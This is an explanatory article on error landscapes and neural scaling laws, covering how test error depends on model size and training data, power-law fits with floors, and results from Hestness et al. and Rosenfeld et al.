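# Error landscapes of neural networks: how test error depends jointly on training data and model size in vision and language

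## What an error landscape is and how to read one

An error landscape is the test error of a family of neural networks as a function of network size and the amount of training data. Researchers measure one by training a separate network for each pairing of model size and training-set size, then plotting the errors as heights above a grid. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld et al., 2019) used the term for both image classifiers and language models. Language-model researchers more often refer to a loss surface and to scaling laws, which are formulas that summarise the surface or a single line across it.

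### The quantities and the grid

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers in many small steps until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples, the training set. A network can do well on those examples by memorising them, so the error landscape records its error on a separate test set that was not used in training.

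N is the number of parameters and D is the number of distinct training examples. For an image classifier, an example is an image with a label. A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word, and D counts tokens. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained their classifiers for ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, by going through the training images 90 times, but D counts each image only once.

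For image classifiers, the height of the surface is usually the error rate, the share of test images that the network misclassifies. For language models, it is the cross-entropy loss. The model assigns a probability p to the actual next token at each position in the test text, and the loss is the average of −ln p over all positions. The value of −ln p is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Below, "error" refers to either measure unless the difference matters.

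A parameter count alone does not specify a network, because ten million parameters can make a few wide layers or many narrow ones. A landscape therefore also needs a scaling policy, a rule for how the network grows. Rosenfeld and colleagues mostly varied the width, multiplying the number of channels in every layer by a constant factor, and kept the training settings the same throughout. They shrank D by drawing random subsets of the training data and left the test set unchanged. A different scaling policy gives a different landscape. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a predictable power law relating final loss to compute, data and network size, which is also a regularity within one architectural family.

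Grids have become large. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) reports one with 134 language-model runs at Meta. It spans 15 model sizes, from 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters, and 16 data budgets, from 316 million to 316 billion tokens. The runs cover a little over half of the 240 possible pairs.

### A different surface with a similar name

An error landscape differs from a "loss landscape", which usually means the loss of a single network as a function of its own weights. To plot a loss landscape in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) took the weights θ of a trained network, chose two directions δ and η in weight space, and computed the loss at θ + aδ + bη for many values of a and b. The resulting surface can have basins, ridges and saddle points, and training is a path downhill across it.

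Model size and training data are fixed across a weight-space surface, but they are the axes of an error landscape. Each point on an error landscape is a separately trained network, so training does not trace a path across it. An error landscape also takes far more compute to chart. Chen, Hadler and colleagues (2026), in *Landscaper*, charted the weight-space surface around saved copies of a language model on grids of 11 by 11 points. Each grid took 121 evaluations of slightly altered weights and no further training. An error landscape with the same resolution would take 121 training runs.

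### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Rosenfeld and colleagues used logarithmic scales on all three axes, so equal distances represent equal factors. One reason is that the values span a wide range. Their ImageNet networks came in seven sizes, each four times as large as the last, so six of the seven would fall in the leftmost quarter of a linear axis.

The other reason to use logarithmic axes is that they turn a power law into a straight line. A power law has the form y = a·x^(−k), where k is called the exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a − k·log x, which is a line with slope −k.

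Suppose a classifier's error is 5·D^(−0.25), where D is the number of training examples. At ten thousand examples, D^(−0.25) is 0.1, so the error is 0.5. At a hundred million examples, it is 0.01, so the error is 0.05. On log-log axes, the line falls by one factor of ten as D grows by four factors of ten, so its slope is −0.25.

Multiplying the data by a given factor removes the same fraction of the error at any starting size. With an exponent of 0.25, each doubling multiplies the error by 2^(−0.25), or 0.84, and so removes about 16% of it. The absolute reduction shrinks quickly as the data grows. Doubling from 10,000 examples lowers the error by 0.08, while doubling from 50 million to 100 million lowers it by less than 0.01. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) calculates that halving the error takes 2^(1/k) times as much of the resource, where k is the exponent. That is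 16 times the data for an exponent of 0.25 and 1,024 times for an exponent of 0.1.

Most tasks also have a floor, E, which is the error that would remain however large N and D became. Some photographs are ambiguous or mislabeled. In text, several words can reasonably come next. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) identify the floor of the loss with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that remains even for an ideal predictor. Adding a floor of 0.1 to the example changes it as follows.

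| D | Error without a floor | Error with a floor of 0.1 | Steepness of the curve with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 100 thousand | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 10 million | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| 100 million | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

A straight line through the two end points, 0.6 and 0.15, has a slope of −0.15, although the exponent in the formula is still 0.25. Extending the line makes the mistake larger. At a trillion examples, the line gives an error of about 0.04, well under the floor, while the formula gives 0.105.

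Subtracting the floor and plotting only the excess gives a straight line again, with slope −0.25. But the floor isn't known in advance, so it has to be estimated in the same fit as the exponent, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that an error in one distorts the other. In the example, a guessed floor of 0.05 gives an exponent of 0.19 between the two end points, and a guess of 0.12 gives 0.30. A published exponent therefore means little without the floor estimated alongside it.

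### The shape of the surface

On a grid with N on one axis and D on the other, the error surface is high where either quantity is tiny and low where both are large.

The highest part of the surface is a plateau at the error rate of random guessing, which is 0.9 for ten equally common classes and 0.999 for a thousand. A network with almost no parameters or almost no data can do no better than this. Past the plateau the surface slopes downward, and power laws describe it well along both axes. It then flattens along each axis at a height that depends on the position along the other. If N stays fixed and D grows, the error falls until the network's size prevents further improvement; Zhao calls such a network capacity-limited. If D stays fixed and N grows, the error falls until the amount of data prevents further improvement, and the network is data-limited.

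A slice is the curve you get by holding either model size N or training data D fixed. The slice at fixed N is a learning curve. It begins with a plateau, continues into a straight stretch, which is the only part a single exponent describes, and then flattens.

The simplest formula with the right behaviour below the plateau is the additive one, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. The floor, a penalty for limited size and a penalty for limited data simply add up. (In this notation α always belongs to model size and β to data; several papers use the letters the other way round.) The running example extends to two axes if network size follows the same rule as data:

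Error = 0.1 + 5·N^(−0.25) + 5·D^(−0.25)

For a network with 100 million parameters the middle term is 0.05, so its learning curve levels off at 0.15. With one million parameters the curve levels off at about 0.26. Each curve on its own looks exactly like a power law with a floor, but neither value is the true floor. Someone who has measured only one model size cannot tell whether the remaining error comes from the task or from the network, which is much of the reason to measure along both axes.

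Slices also cross when the horizontal axis shows computation instead of data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes this for the additive formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which smaller models improve faster at first but level off at a higher error. A small network needs less computation per example, so it can train on more data with the same computation, until its size limits further improvement.

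As N or D shrinks toward zero, the additive formula's value grows without limit, whereas real error levels off at the rate expected from random guessing. In the running example, the formula gives an error rate above 1.6 for a hundred training images, which is impossible. The formula in *Practical Scaling Laws* has a ceiling for this reason.

### Contours of equal error

The surface can be drawn as a contour map, with N on one axis, D on the other, and lines joining all pairs that give the same error. In the running example, the contour for an error of 0.3 consists of the pairs whose two penalties add up to 0.2. With 6.25 million parameters and 6.25 million examples, for instance, each penalty is 0.1. To reach the same error, a network with 100 million parameters needs 1.2 million examples, and one with ten billion still needs about 540,000. Below 390,625 examples, no network of any size reaches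 0.3, because the data penalty alone exceeds 0.2.

The contour is therefore shaped like an L with a rounded corner, and each arm runs almost parallel to an axis. One arm approaches a minimum amount of data and the other a minimum number of parameters. If either quantity is below its minimum, no amount of the other can make up for it.

Economists have a vocabulary for this. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) treats model size and data as complements, inputs that work best when they grow together. The extreme case is a Leontief technology, after the economist Wassily Leontief, in which more of one input alone yields nothing, as extra wheels yield no extra cars; its contours are exact right-angled Ls. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input can replace the other. It is 0 for the exact L, and inputs count as complements as long as it stays under 1. *A Theory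 of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* gives a value of about 0.76 for the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, so the exact L is a deliberate simplification and the real corner is a good deal softer. (For an additive formula with equal exponents α the elasticity works out at 1/(1 + α), which is 0.8 in the running example.)

Contours also show how much computation an error level requires. Training a language model takes roughly 6·N·D arithmetic operations, so on logarithmic axes all pairs that need the same computation lie on a straight line that falls at 45 degrees. The pair that reaches an error level with the least computation is where the contour just touches such a line, somewhere on the bend of the L. In the running example, N and D are both 6.25 million at that point. On the same contour, the pair with 100 million parameters needs about three times as much computation, and the pair with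 ten billion about 140 times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues plotted these contours for language models and connected the points of least computation, which lie on a straight line in their additive fit.

### Predicting expensive runs from cheap ones

Researchers map these surfaces mainly to make predictions. The largest language models cost so much that a developer can usually train each only once, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, and must choose N and D beforehand. A formula fitted to smaller runs estimates the error at sizes nobody has tried and the best way to divide a budget between parameters and data.

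The saving can be large because a few of the largest runs use most of a grid's computation. On a full grid where both N and D double at every step, the largest run takes about a quarter of the computation, and the nine runs that combine the three largest model sizes with the three largest data sizes together take about three quarters. Videau and colleagues observe the same pattern in commonly used grids and consider it wasteful to sample densely among the largest runs.

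It is less clear how far the small runs in the grid can be trusted. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) note that experiments, rather than the final training run, now account for most of the cost of developing a model, so forecasts from small runs have yet to deliver the savings that scaling laws seemed to offer. They attribute much of this to tuning. Small networks were far more sensitive than large ones to settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), and their small runs followed a power law only after an extensive search for good settings at every size.

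## How error falls as training data grows

Forecasts from small runs work only if error falls along a regular curve. The first broad evidence that it does came from *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu. They measured learning curves for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of computing time on graphics processors (GPUs).

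Earlier theory mostly suggested power laws with an exponent of 0.5 or 1. An exponent of 0.5 can arise, for example, when you estimate a coin's bias by counting heads. The typical error is proportional to 1/√D, where D is the number of tosses, so four times as many tosses halve it. The errors of Baidu's networks also followed power laws, but nearly all the exponents lay between 0.07 and 0.35, and no theory of the time explained them.

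### The 2017 experiments

For each task, Hestness and colleagues started with a leading network design and a large dataset. They shuffled the dataset and drew subsets of 0.1% of the data, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, about doubling the size each time. The largest subset was typically 100 to 1,000 times as large as the smallest. They tested every network for a task on the same held-out examples.

They then looked for the best network for each shard. For the smallest shard, they trained many versions of the original design with fewer or narrower layers and kept the one with the lowest held-out error. For each larger shard, they scaled up the best network from the previous shard, tried a random selection of candidates, and in most cases also searched over training settings. They switched off weight decay and similar methods that limit memorising, because these can reduce a network's effective capacity.

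The language, translation and speech models were recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and keep a memory of earlier elements. The best-known recurrent design is the LSTM (long short-term memory network). The image classifiers were ResNets, deep networks with connections that skip over layers.

| Task | Measure of error | Data exponent | Error removed by doubling the data | Exponent for growth of the best model size |
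|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, predicting words | Cross-entropy | 0.066 | 4% | 0.69 to 0.78 |
| Language, predicting characters | Cross-entropy | 0.094 | 6% | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| Translation | Share of tokens wrong | 0.128 | 8% | – |
| ImageNet | Top-1 error | 0.309 | 19% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | Top-5 error | 0.488 | 29% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 0.35 | 22% | 0.57 |
| Speech | Share of characters wrong | 0.299 | 19% | – |

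With an exponent of 0.066, halving the loss of a word model takes about 36,000 times as much text. The three ImageNet rows come from the same networks and photographs and differ only in the error measure, so comparing exponents makes sense only when the measure is the same. Top-1 error is the ordinary error rate. Top-5 error counts an answer as right if the correct category is among the network's five best guesses.

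Hestness and colleagues divided the learning curve into a small-data region, a power-law region and an irreducible-error region. On ImageNet, the small-data region, where a network does no better than guessing, lasted until the training subsets held about 25 photographs per category. The team saw the irreducible-error region, where error reaches a floor, only in toy problems. They also found that a badly tuned network can stay at the guessing level even with plenty of data, so a flat start to the curve does not always mean that data is too scarce.

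### Slices and the envelope

Hestness and colleagues saw networks become capacity-limited when they trained Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser, at several sizes. Error levelled off at about 170 hours of audio for a version with 1.7 million parameters and at about 860 hours for one with 6 million. The error of a version with 87 million parameters stayed close to the straight line for much longer. The 3.5-fold increase from 1.7 to 6 million parameters let the network use five times as much audio.

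Each of these curves is a slice at fixed N. The envelope is the lowest error that any of the networks reaches at each amount of data, and every data exponent in the table describes an envelope. For translation, the team measured both slices and an envelope. Two fixed networks, with 17 and 48 million parameters, followed a power law plus a constant, with exponents of 0.360 and 0.300. The envelope, fitted without a constant, had an exponent of only 0.128.

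The best points of these steep curves form a shallow envelope because a slice's exponent applies only to the part of the error above its own plateau. When that part makes up 36% of the total error, a slice with an exponent of 0.360 has a slope of 0.36 × 0.360, or about 0.13, on log-log axes. A smooth slice has the same slope as the envelope where they touch.

Someone who plans to enlarge the network along with the dataset needs the envelope. If the network's size is fixed, perhaps because it has to run on a phone, the slice is the right curve for deciding whether more data is worth collecting.

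The search for the best network also showed that the model size with the lowest error on a given dataset grew as a power law in D, with exponents from 0.57 for ResNets to 0.92 for some of the character models. With ten times the data, the best size was therefore 3.7 times as many parameters for ResNets and 8.3 times as many for those character models. The size that makes the best use of a computing budget may differ.

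### Whether a better design changes the slope

Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better network design moves the line down but does not make it steeper. Among their word models, two-layer LSTMs, four-layer LSTMs and a rather different recurrent design all had nearly the same exponent, although the four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5% less accurate than the two-layer ones. Two dissimilar speech recognisers had exponents of 0.299 and 0.296. The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes, also made little difference to the slope. Character models trained with Adam had about 5% lower loss than those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with almost the same exponent. The best model size was 8 to 11 times as large with Adam as with SGD.

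If the claim holds, researchers can compare designs on small datasets, since a design that is 5% better there will stay 5% better on large ones. But the evidence for the claim is limited, because the team tested only one family of networks for translation and one for images, and all their language models were recurrent. They did not test transformers, which process all the tokens of a passage in parallel and now dominate language modelling.

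The best later support comes from translation. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained networks on up to 512 million pairs of English and German sentences. They fitted the loss at a fixed model size with

L = a·(1/D + C)^p

The constant C is smaller for networks with more capacity. While 1/D is much larger than C, the loss falls as D^(−p). The researchers fitted three networks of about 300 million parameters with a shared exponent, p = 0.285, and judged the fit good. The networks were an encoder-decoder transformer, a decoder-only transformer, and a hybrid with an LSTM decoder. Sharing the exponent is a looser test than fitting each network separately and comparing the exponents.

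If two designs have equal exponents, the worse one needs more data by the same factor at every scale to reach the same error. The fitted constants imply that the hybrid needs about 8% more sentence pairs than the two-part transformer while data is the limiting factor. The 0.285 is a slice exponent, so it corresponds to the 0.300 or 0.360 in the 2017 translation results, not the envelope exponent of 0.128.

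Most changes to the data also had little effect on the exponent, p. When Bansal and colleagues filtered web-crawled sentence pairs or added random errors to clean ones, p stayed between about 0.28 and 0.30. The exception was back-translation, in which another network supplies the English side of each pair by translating real German text. This lowered p from about 0.28 to about 0.19. The translating network makes systematic mistakes, which do not average out as more examples are added.

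Other results go against the claim. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares how much computation LSTMs and modern transformers need to reach the same loss. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the lines were parallel, that factor would have stayed constant. However, model size and data both change as computation grows, so this comparison does not isolate the data exponent. The gaps between Adam and SGD and between older and newer transformers did look constant, which agrees with the 2017 findings.

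The largest differences in slope come from outside vision and language. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. If you rotate a molecule, the forces rotate with it, and some network designs have this symmetry built in. The data exponent was 0.31 for a network without built-in symmetry, and 0.39, 0.50 and 0.75 for three designs with progressively richer symmetry. Penalizing an ordinary network for violating the symmetry during training did not improve its slope against computation.

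The data exponent can also differ in networks that are too shallow or too narrow. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025), the exponent of simple fully connected networks depended on depth for one or two hidden layers but hardly changed between three and five. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues found in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) that the exponent of image classifiers rose with width up to a critical width, and that depth had less effect.

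So the 2017 claim seems about right for deep, reasonably wide, general-purpose networks, at least when the designs being compared are fairly similar. It fails when one design has a regularity of the task built in and another must learn it from examples. It is less clear whether the move from LSTMs to transformers changed the data exponent, because the translation results and the computation results suggest different answers.

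### What happens when a fit leaves out the floor

The exponent of 0.066 for word models looks far too small next to later values. Hoffmann and colleagues originally estimated a data exponent of 0.28 for their transformers, and a later refit gave 0.37. Better networks might explain some of the gap, but much of it could come from the fitting method, because Hestness and colleagues fitted a straight line to the loss itself, whereas the later fits include a floor below which the loss cannot fall.

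Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out the floor can easily understate an exponent by more than a factor of two. Their example varies model size while holding training data fixed, using six models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models all trained on 300 billion tokens. Without a floor, the fitted exponent was little more than half as large as with one, and the mean squared error of the fit was almost ten times as large.

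The effect along the data axis can be even larger. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the additive formula to Hoffmann's runs, they got a floor of 1.82 and a data exponent of 0.37. For a network so large that its size no longer matters, that formula gives a loss of 2.88 at one billion tokens and 2.01 at 100 billion. On log-log axes, a straight line through those two points has a slope of only 0.08, which is in the range that Hestness and colleagues reported for language. A slope of 0.07 and an exponent of 0.37 can therefore describe much the same behaviour. Because the networks and texts were different, this does not show what exponent Hestness and colleagues would have found with a floor.

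### Filling in a surface with examples

Bahri and colleagues offer two explanations for power laws in D, one for networks short of data and one for networks short of capacity.

They call the first case resolution-limited. Suppose the network is large enough to fit every training example. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, but real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, such as the lighting or the angle of view. If there are d such ways, the possible photographs form a d-dimensional surface, or manifold, inside the much larger space of pixel values. Each training example gives the network the right answer at one point of the manifold, and the network interpolates between these points.

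With D training examples scattered over a d-dimensional manifold, the distance from a new photograph to its nearest training example shrinks in proportion to D^(−1/d). Halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples, or 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. The loss is zero at a training example and grows as some power of the distance from it, so the loss falls as a power of D. If the network joins the training examples with roughly flat pieces, its error is proportional to the square of the distance. A squared-error loss is then proportional to the fourth power of the distance, so it falls as D^(−4/d).

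Under the formula 4/d, an exponent of 0.35 would mean that the data has about 11 dimensions. Bahri and colleagues tested the formula on artificial data, for which they chose d, and the measured exponents closely matched 4/d. The relationship was less clear for standard image datasets, whose dimension they had to estimate.

Two further experiments are consistent with a link between the exponent and the data manifold. Merging the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, into broader ones did not change the exponent, while adding random noise to the images of a similar dataset strongly affected it. Merging categories changes the labels but not the manifold, whereas noise gives the images new ways to vary. In translation, however, Bansal and colleagues found that random noise in the source sentences had no such effect, so the noise result does not hold for every kind of data.

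The other case, which Bahri and colleagues call variance-limited, applies to a fixed network with far more data than it can use. Its error is already close to the plateau for its size, and the remaining excess comes from the randomness of the training sample. The variance of an average over D examples is proportional to 1/D, and if the loss responds smoothly to such fluctuations, the excess also falls as 1/D. The exponent is therefore 1, whatever the data. Bahri and colleagues measured exponents close to 1 for small networks of several kinds on several datasets.

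For a fixed model size, the error curve should therefore start with a shallow slope that depends on the data, then approach its plateau with an exponent of 1. The formula from Bansal and colleagues does this, with the change occurring where D is about 1/C. For their encoder-decoder transformer, that is roughly 18 million sentence pairs, beyond which enlarging the network helps much more than adding data. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues fitted a single exponent to the error curves of fixed-size translation networks, but those curves may include both kinds of behaviour.

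Both exponents can apply at the same point of the error surface. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) describes this for linear models, where error follows the resolution-limited exponent as the scarcer of training data and model size grows, and the variance-limited exponent as the other grows.

### Power laws in text

Barkeshli and colleagues note that text, as a sequence of separate symbols, has no obvious manifold. Most explanations of how error falls for language start instead from power laws in the text itself, such as Zipf's law for word frequencies. If a network learns common patterns before rarer ones, and the frequencies of the patterns follow a power law, then the loss will also follow one.

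Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, turned this kind of idea into a numerical prediction using two properties of the text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them. They found that the correlation falls roughly as n^(−c). The second is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. With n tokens of context, the remaining uncertainty exceeds its minimum by roughly n^(−h).

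Random fluctuations in a sample of D tokens are about 1/√D in size and hide any weaker correlation. A network can therefore learn to use context only up to the distance n at which the correlation, n^(−c), falls to D^(−1/2), which gives n = D^(1/(2c)). Substituting this distance into n^(−h) shows that the loss above the floor falls as D^(−h/(2c)), so the data exponent is h/(2c).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, h was 0.325 and c was 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, h was 0.265 and c was 0.94, which gives 0.141. The researchers trained several kinds of transformer from scratch, and the measured slopes agreed with these predictions within the margins of error. They could not get h by counting, because long contexts almost never repeat, so they estimated it from the losses of trained models. Models with quite different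 designs gave similar values of h.

The derivation assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the context within its reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks, giving them a lower exponent. The regression networks with one or two hidden layers fit that expectation. Their tests covered contexts of a few tens of tokens, while current models handle more than 100,000. They also derived the exponent for the loss above its floor but compared it with plots of the loss itself, which may partly explain why their values are so much lower than 0.28 or 0.37.

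### Power laws without power laws in the data

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether error can fall as a power law when the training data contains no power laws. They built a random network of 8,192 points with about 53,000 links and generated sequences by walking across it, moving at each step to a randomly chosen neighbour. They then trained a transformer to predict the next point. The data contains no power laws because all points have similar numbers of links, so they turn up about equally often, and correlations along the walk die out exponentially.

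For transformers with two layers, the loss fell as a power law in both training data and model size, with average exponents of 0.75 and 1.03. Both fits included a floor on the loss. Exponential curves fitted to the loss against training data, at fixed model size, had a mean squared error about 24 times that of the power laws. The task is close to filling in a table of possible moves. Counting the moves in the training data would give a data exponent of 1, so the transformers improved more slowly with data than a simple count would.

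They then made the data more like language in stages. The simplest sequences came from a table of which token follows which in web text. Later ones came from small transformers trained on web text, and the last stage was the web text itself. The data exponent stayed between roughly 0.4 and 0.55, while the model-size exponent fell from 0.98 to 0.5 or less.

These experiments show that the loss can follow a power law even when the data does not. The power laws in real text may still matter, and a walk with more varied link strengths gave somewhat cleaner fits. Barkeshli and colleagues add that their random-walk results depended on a careful search for training settings, and that the fitted exponents changed with the range of points included.

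Another possible source of the power law is training. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, start from the softmax, which converts a network's outputs into probabilities. In text, the next token is often nearly certain, and a softmax can approach certainty only if training pushes the outputs further and further apart. Training's corrections to the outputs weaken as the softmax gets closer to certainty. They calculate that the loss above its floor then falls as the −1/3 power of training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates of all steps. Language models usually see each token only once, so training time and data grow together, and the data exponent is also about 1/3.

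This goes further than the 2017 claim by Hestness and colleagues, who found one slope per task. Liu and Gore expect the same slope across a wide range of texts and model designs, with only the coefficients of the power laws differing. This would also mean that part of the benefit of more data comes from taking more training steps. When they left the exponent free in fits to four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37.

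Barkeshli and colleagues found data exponents of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 for small transformers on web text, and Cagnetta and colleagues found exponents below 0.2 for theirs. Liu and Gore hypothesize that the statistics of the text determine the slope early in training, while predictions are still spread over many tokens, and that the one-third law applies later, but they say this needs more testing. Most of their fits fix the exponent at 1/3 in advance, so they show that 1/3 is compatible with the measurements but do not rule out nearby values.

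## One formula for both axes, tested on images and text

Hestness and colleagues measured how error changes with the amount of data, searching for the best network at each amount. Their curves don't show how a particular network will do on a particular dataset. Rosenfeld and colleagues, from MIT, York University, Harvard and the company Neural Magic, looked for a single formula that gives the error for any pair of N and D. To avoid searching for the best network, they decided in advance how each network would grow.

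*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) credits Rosenfeld and colleagues with the first formula of this kind to take more than one input. *Practical Scaling Laws* credits Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, but their formula dates from 2020, and the preprint by Rosenfeld and colleagues dates from 2019.

### Nine grids

The team measured six landscapes for image classification and three for text.

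| Dataset | Contents | Size | Network | Parameters (approximate) | Grid points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 categories | 1.2 million images | ResNet-50 | 6,200 to 25.5 million | 49 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 categories | 60,000 images | WRN | 2,700 to 45 million | 48 |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 categories | 60,000 images | WRN | 2,700 to 11 million | 42 |
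| DTD | Textures, 47 categories | 5,640 images | WRN | 2,700 to 11 million | 42 |
| Aircraft | 100 types of aircraft | 10,000 images | WRN | 2,700 to 11 million | 42 |
| UCF101 | Video clips of 101 human actions, one image per clip | 13,320 images | WRN | 2,700 to 11 million | 42 |
| PTB | News text | 0.9 million words | AWD-LSTM | 4,900 to 20 million | 42 |
| WikiText-2 | Wikipedia articles | 2 million words | AWD-LSTM | 4,900 to 20 million | 42 |
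| WikiText-103 | Wikipedia articles | 100 million words | Transformer-XL | 10,000 to 41 million | 42 |

WRN is a ResNet variant, AWD-LSTM is an LSTM whose training averages the weights over many steps, and Transformer-XL is a transformer that carries information from one segment of text to the next. For the text models, N excludes the word embeddings, the table that turns each word into a list of numbers.

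Each step along the data axis halves the dataset. For images, the team kept the same fraction of every category, and for text they drew random sentences until they had enough words. Each step along the model axis divides the number of parameters by four, which roughly halves the width, because the number of weights between two layers is proportional to the product of their widths.

Because all training settings stay the same across a grid, the scaling policy completely specifies every network, including those nobody has trained yet. But each point shows the result of one fixed recipe, which may be worse than the best possible result at that size. The image networks on a grid also went through their training images the same number of times, so a network with an eighth of the images took an eighth of the training steps. Part of the benefit of more data in these grids may therefore come from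 longer training.

### From two slices to one surface

On all the datasets, the slices fell and then levelled off at a height that depended on the quantity held fixed. A power law plus a constant described each slice well:

With D fixed: error ≈ b(D)·N^(−α(D)) + plateau(D)

With N fixed: error ≈ a(N)·D^(−β(N)) + plateau(N)

(The paper uses α for data and β for model size, the reverse of the notation here.)

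Later measurements on CIFAR-100 show the same flattening along the model axis. *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) describes 90 runs with two families of small image networks, all under 20 million parameters. The local slope of error against N shrank from 0.23 for the smallest networks to about 0.10 for the largest. One family, MobileNetV2, had almost stopped improving at 19.8 million parameters (a local slope of 0.006), while the other was still improving. The height of the plateau therefore depends on the network's design as well as on D.

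Rosenfeld and colleagues turned their observations into five criteria for a formula:

1. As either N or D shrinks to zero, the error approaches the random-guess level.
2. With D fixed, the error falls with N as a power law plus a constant.
3. With N fixed, the error falls with D as a power law plus a constant.
4. Some error remains however large N and D become.
5. The surface is smooth, and the error never rises when N or D grows.

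The second and third criteria together nearly determine the formula. Suppose the dataset stays fixed while the network grows without limit. The term with N disappears, and only plateau(D) remains. But plateau(D) is also the learning curve of an enormous network, and by the third criterion a learning curve is a power law in D plus a constant. The same argument with N and D exchanged shows that plateau(N) is a power law in N plus a constant. A sum with both properties is

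error ≈ a(N)·D^(−β(N)) + b(D)·N^(−α(D)) + c

where c depends on neither quantity. The team then assumed that a, b, α and β are constants too, which gives the additive formula. The observations do not force this last step. It is a simplification, and it is what makes the contributions of model size and data independent of each other.

### Joining the slope to the random-guess plateau

The additive formula meets every criterion except the first, because it grows without limit as N or D shrinks. To cap it, Rosenfeld and colleagues placed it inside another function. Call the additive part s:

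s = D^(−β) + b·N^(−α) + c

The error is then

error = ε₀ · s / √(s² + η²)

where ε₀ is the random-guess level and η is a further constant. The paper writes the fraction as the absolute value of a complex number, which comes to the same thing. It calls the function an envelope, a different use of the word from the envelope of best results in a learning curve.

When s is much larger than η, the fraction is close to 1 and the error stays near the random-guess level. When s is much smaller than η, the fraction is close to s/η, so the error is approximately the additive formula multiplied by a constant. At s = η, the error is 71% of the random-guess level. The constant η therefore sets where the error surface changes from a plateau to a slope.

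The term with D needs no coefficient, because multiplying s and η by the same number leaves the fraction unchanged. For images, ε₀ follows from the number of categories, which leaves five constants to fit. For text, the team also fitted ε₀, making six.

The team chose this function for convenience and did not derive it. Other functions would also work, such as the fraction h/(1 + h) in *Practical Scaling Laws*. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) also includes a random-guess level in its formula for ImageNet error. The choice of function matters more for the error itself than for trade-offs between N and D. The error rises with s, and any two pairs of N and D with the same s have the same error, so the envelope changes the error value on each contour but not the contour's position, which the additive formula determines.

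### The fitted values

The last two columns below, calculated from the fitted constants, give the error of the largest network in the grid trained on the full dataset and the error that remains as N and D grow without limit. These are error rates for images and cross-entropy losses for text.

| Dataset | α (model) | β (data) | b | c | η | ε₀ | Error at full size | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
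| ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 3.63 | 18.50 | 0.999 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.059 | near 0 | 19.77 | 0.90 | 0.05 | near 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 6.93 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| DTD | 1.16 | 0.40 | 0.000043 | near 0 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.75 | near 0 |
| Aircraft | 0.83 | 1.10 | 0.0035 | near 0 | 1.13 | 0.99 | 0.66 | near 0 |
| UCF101 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.047 | near 0 | 2.98 | 0.99 | 0.33 | near 0 |
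| PTB | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 5.00 | 6.27 | 6.10 | 4.27 | 3.80 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 8.23 | 10.38 | 6.21 | 4.36 | 3.86 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 9.04 | 16.34 | 6.60 | 3.54 | 3.20 |

These constants require specific units for N and D, and raw counts do not work. With raw counts of 1.2 million images and 25.5 million parameters, the first two terms of s for ImageNet add up to less than 0.0001. Even for the smallest model and dataset in the grid, they add up to less than 0.005, while c is 3.63. The formula would therefore give an error of 0.19 at every point of the grid.

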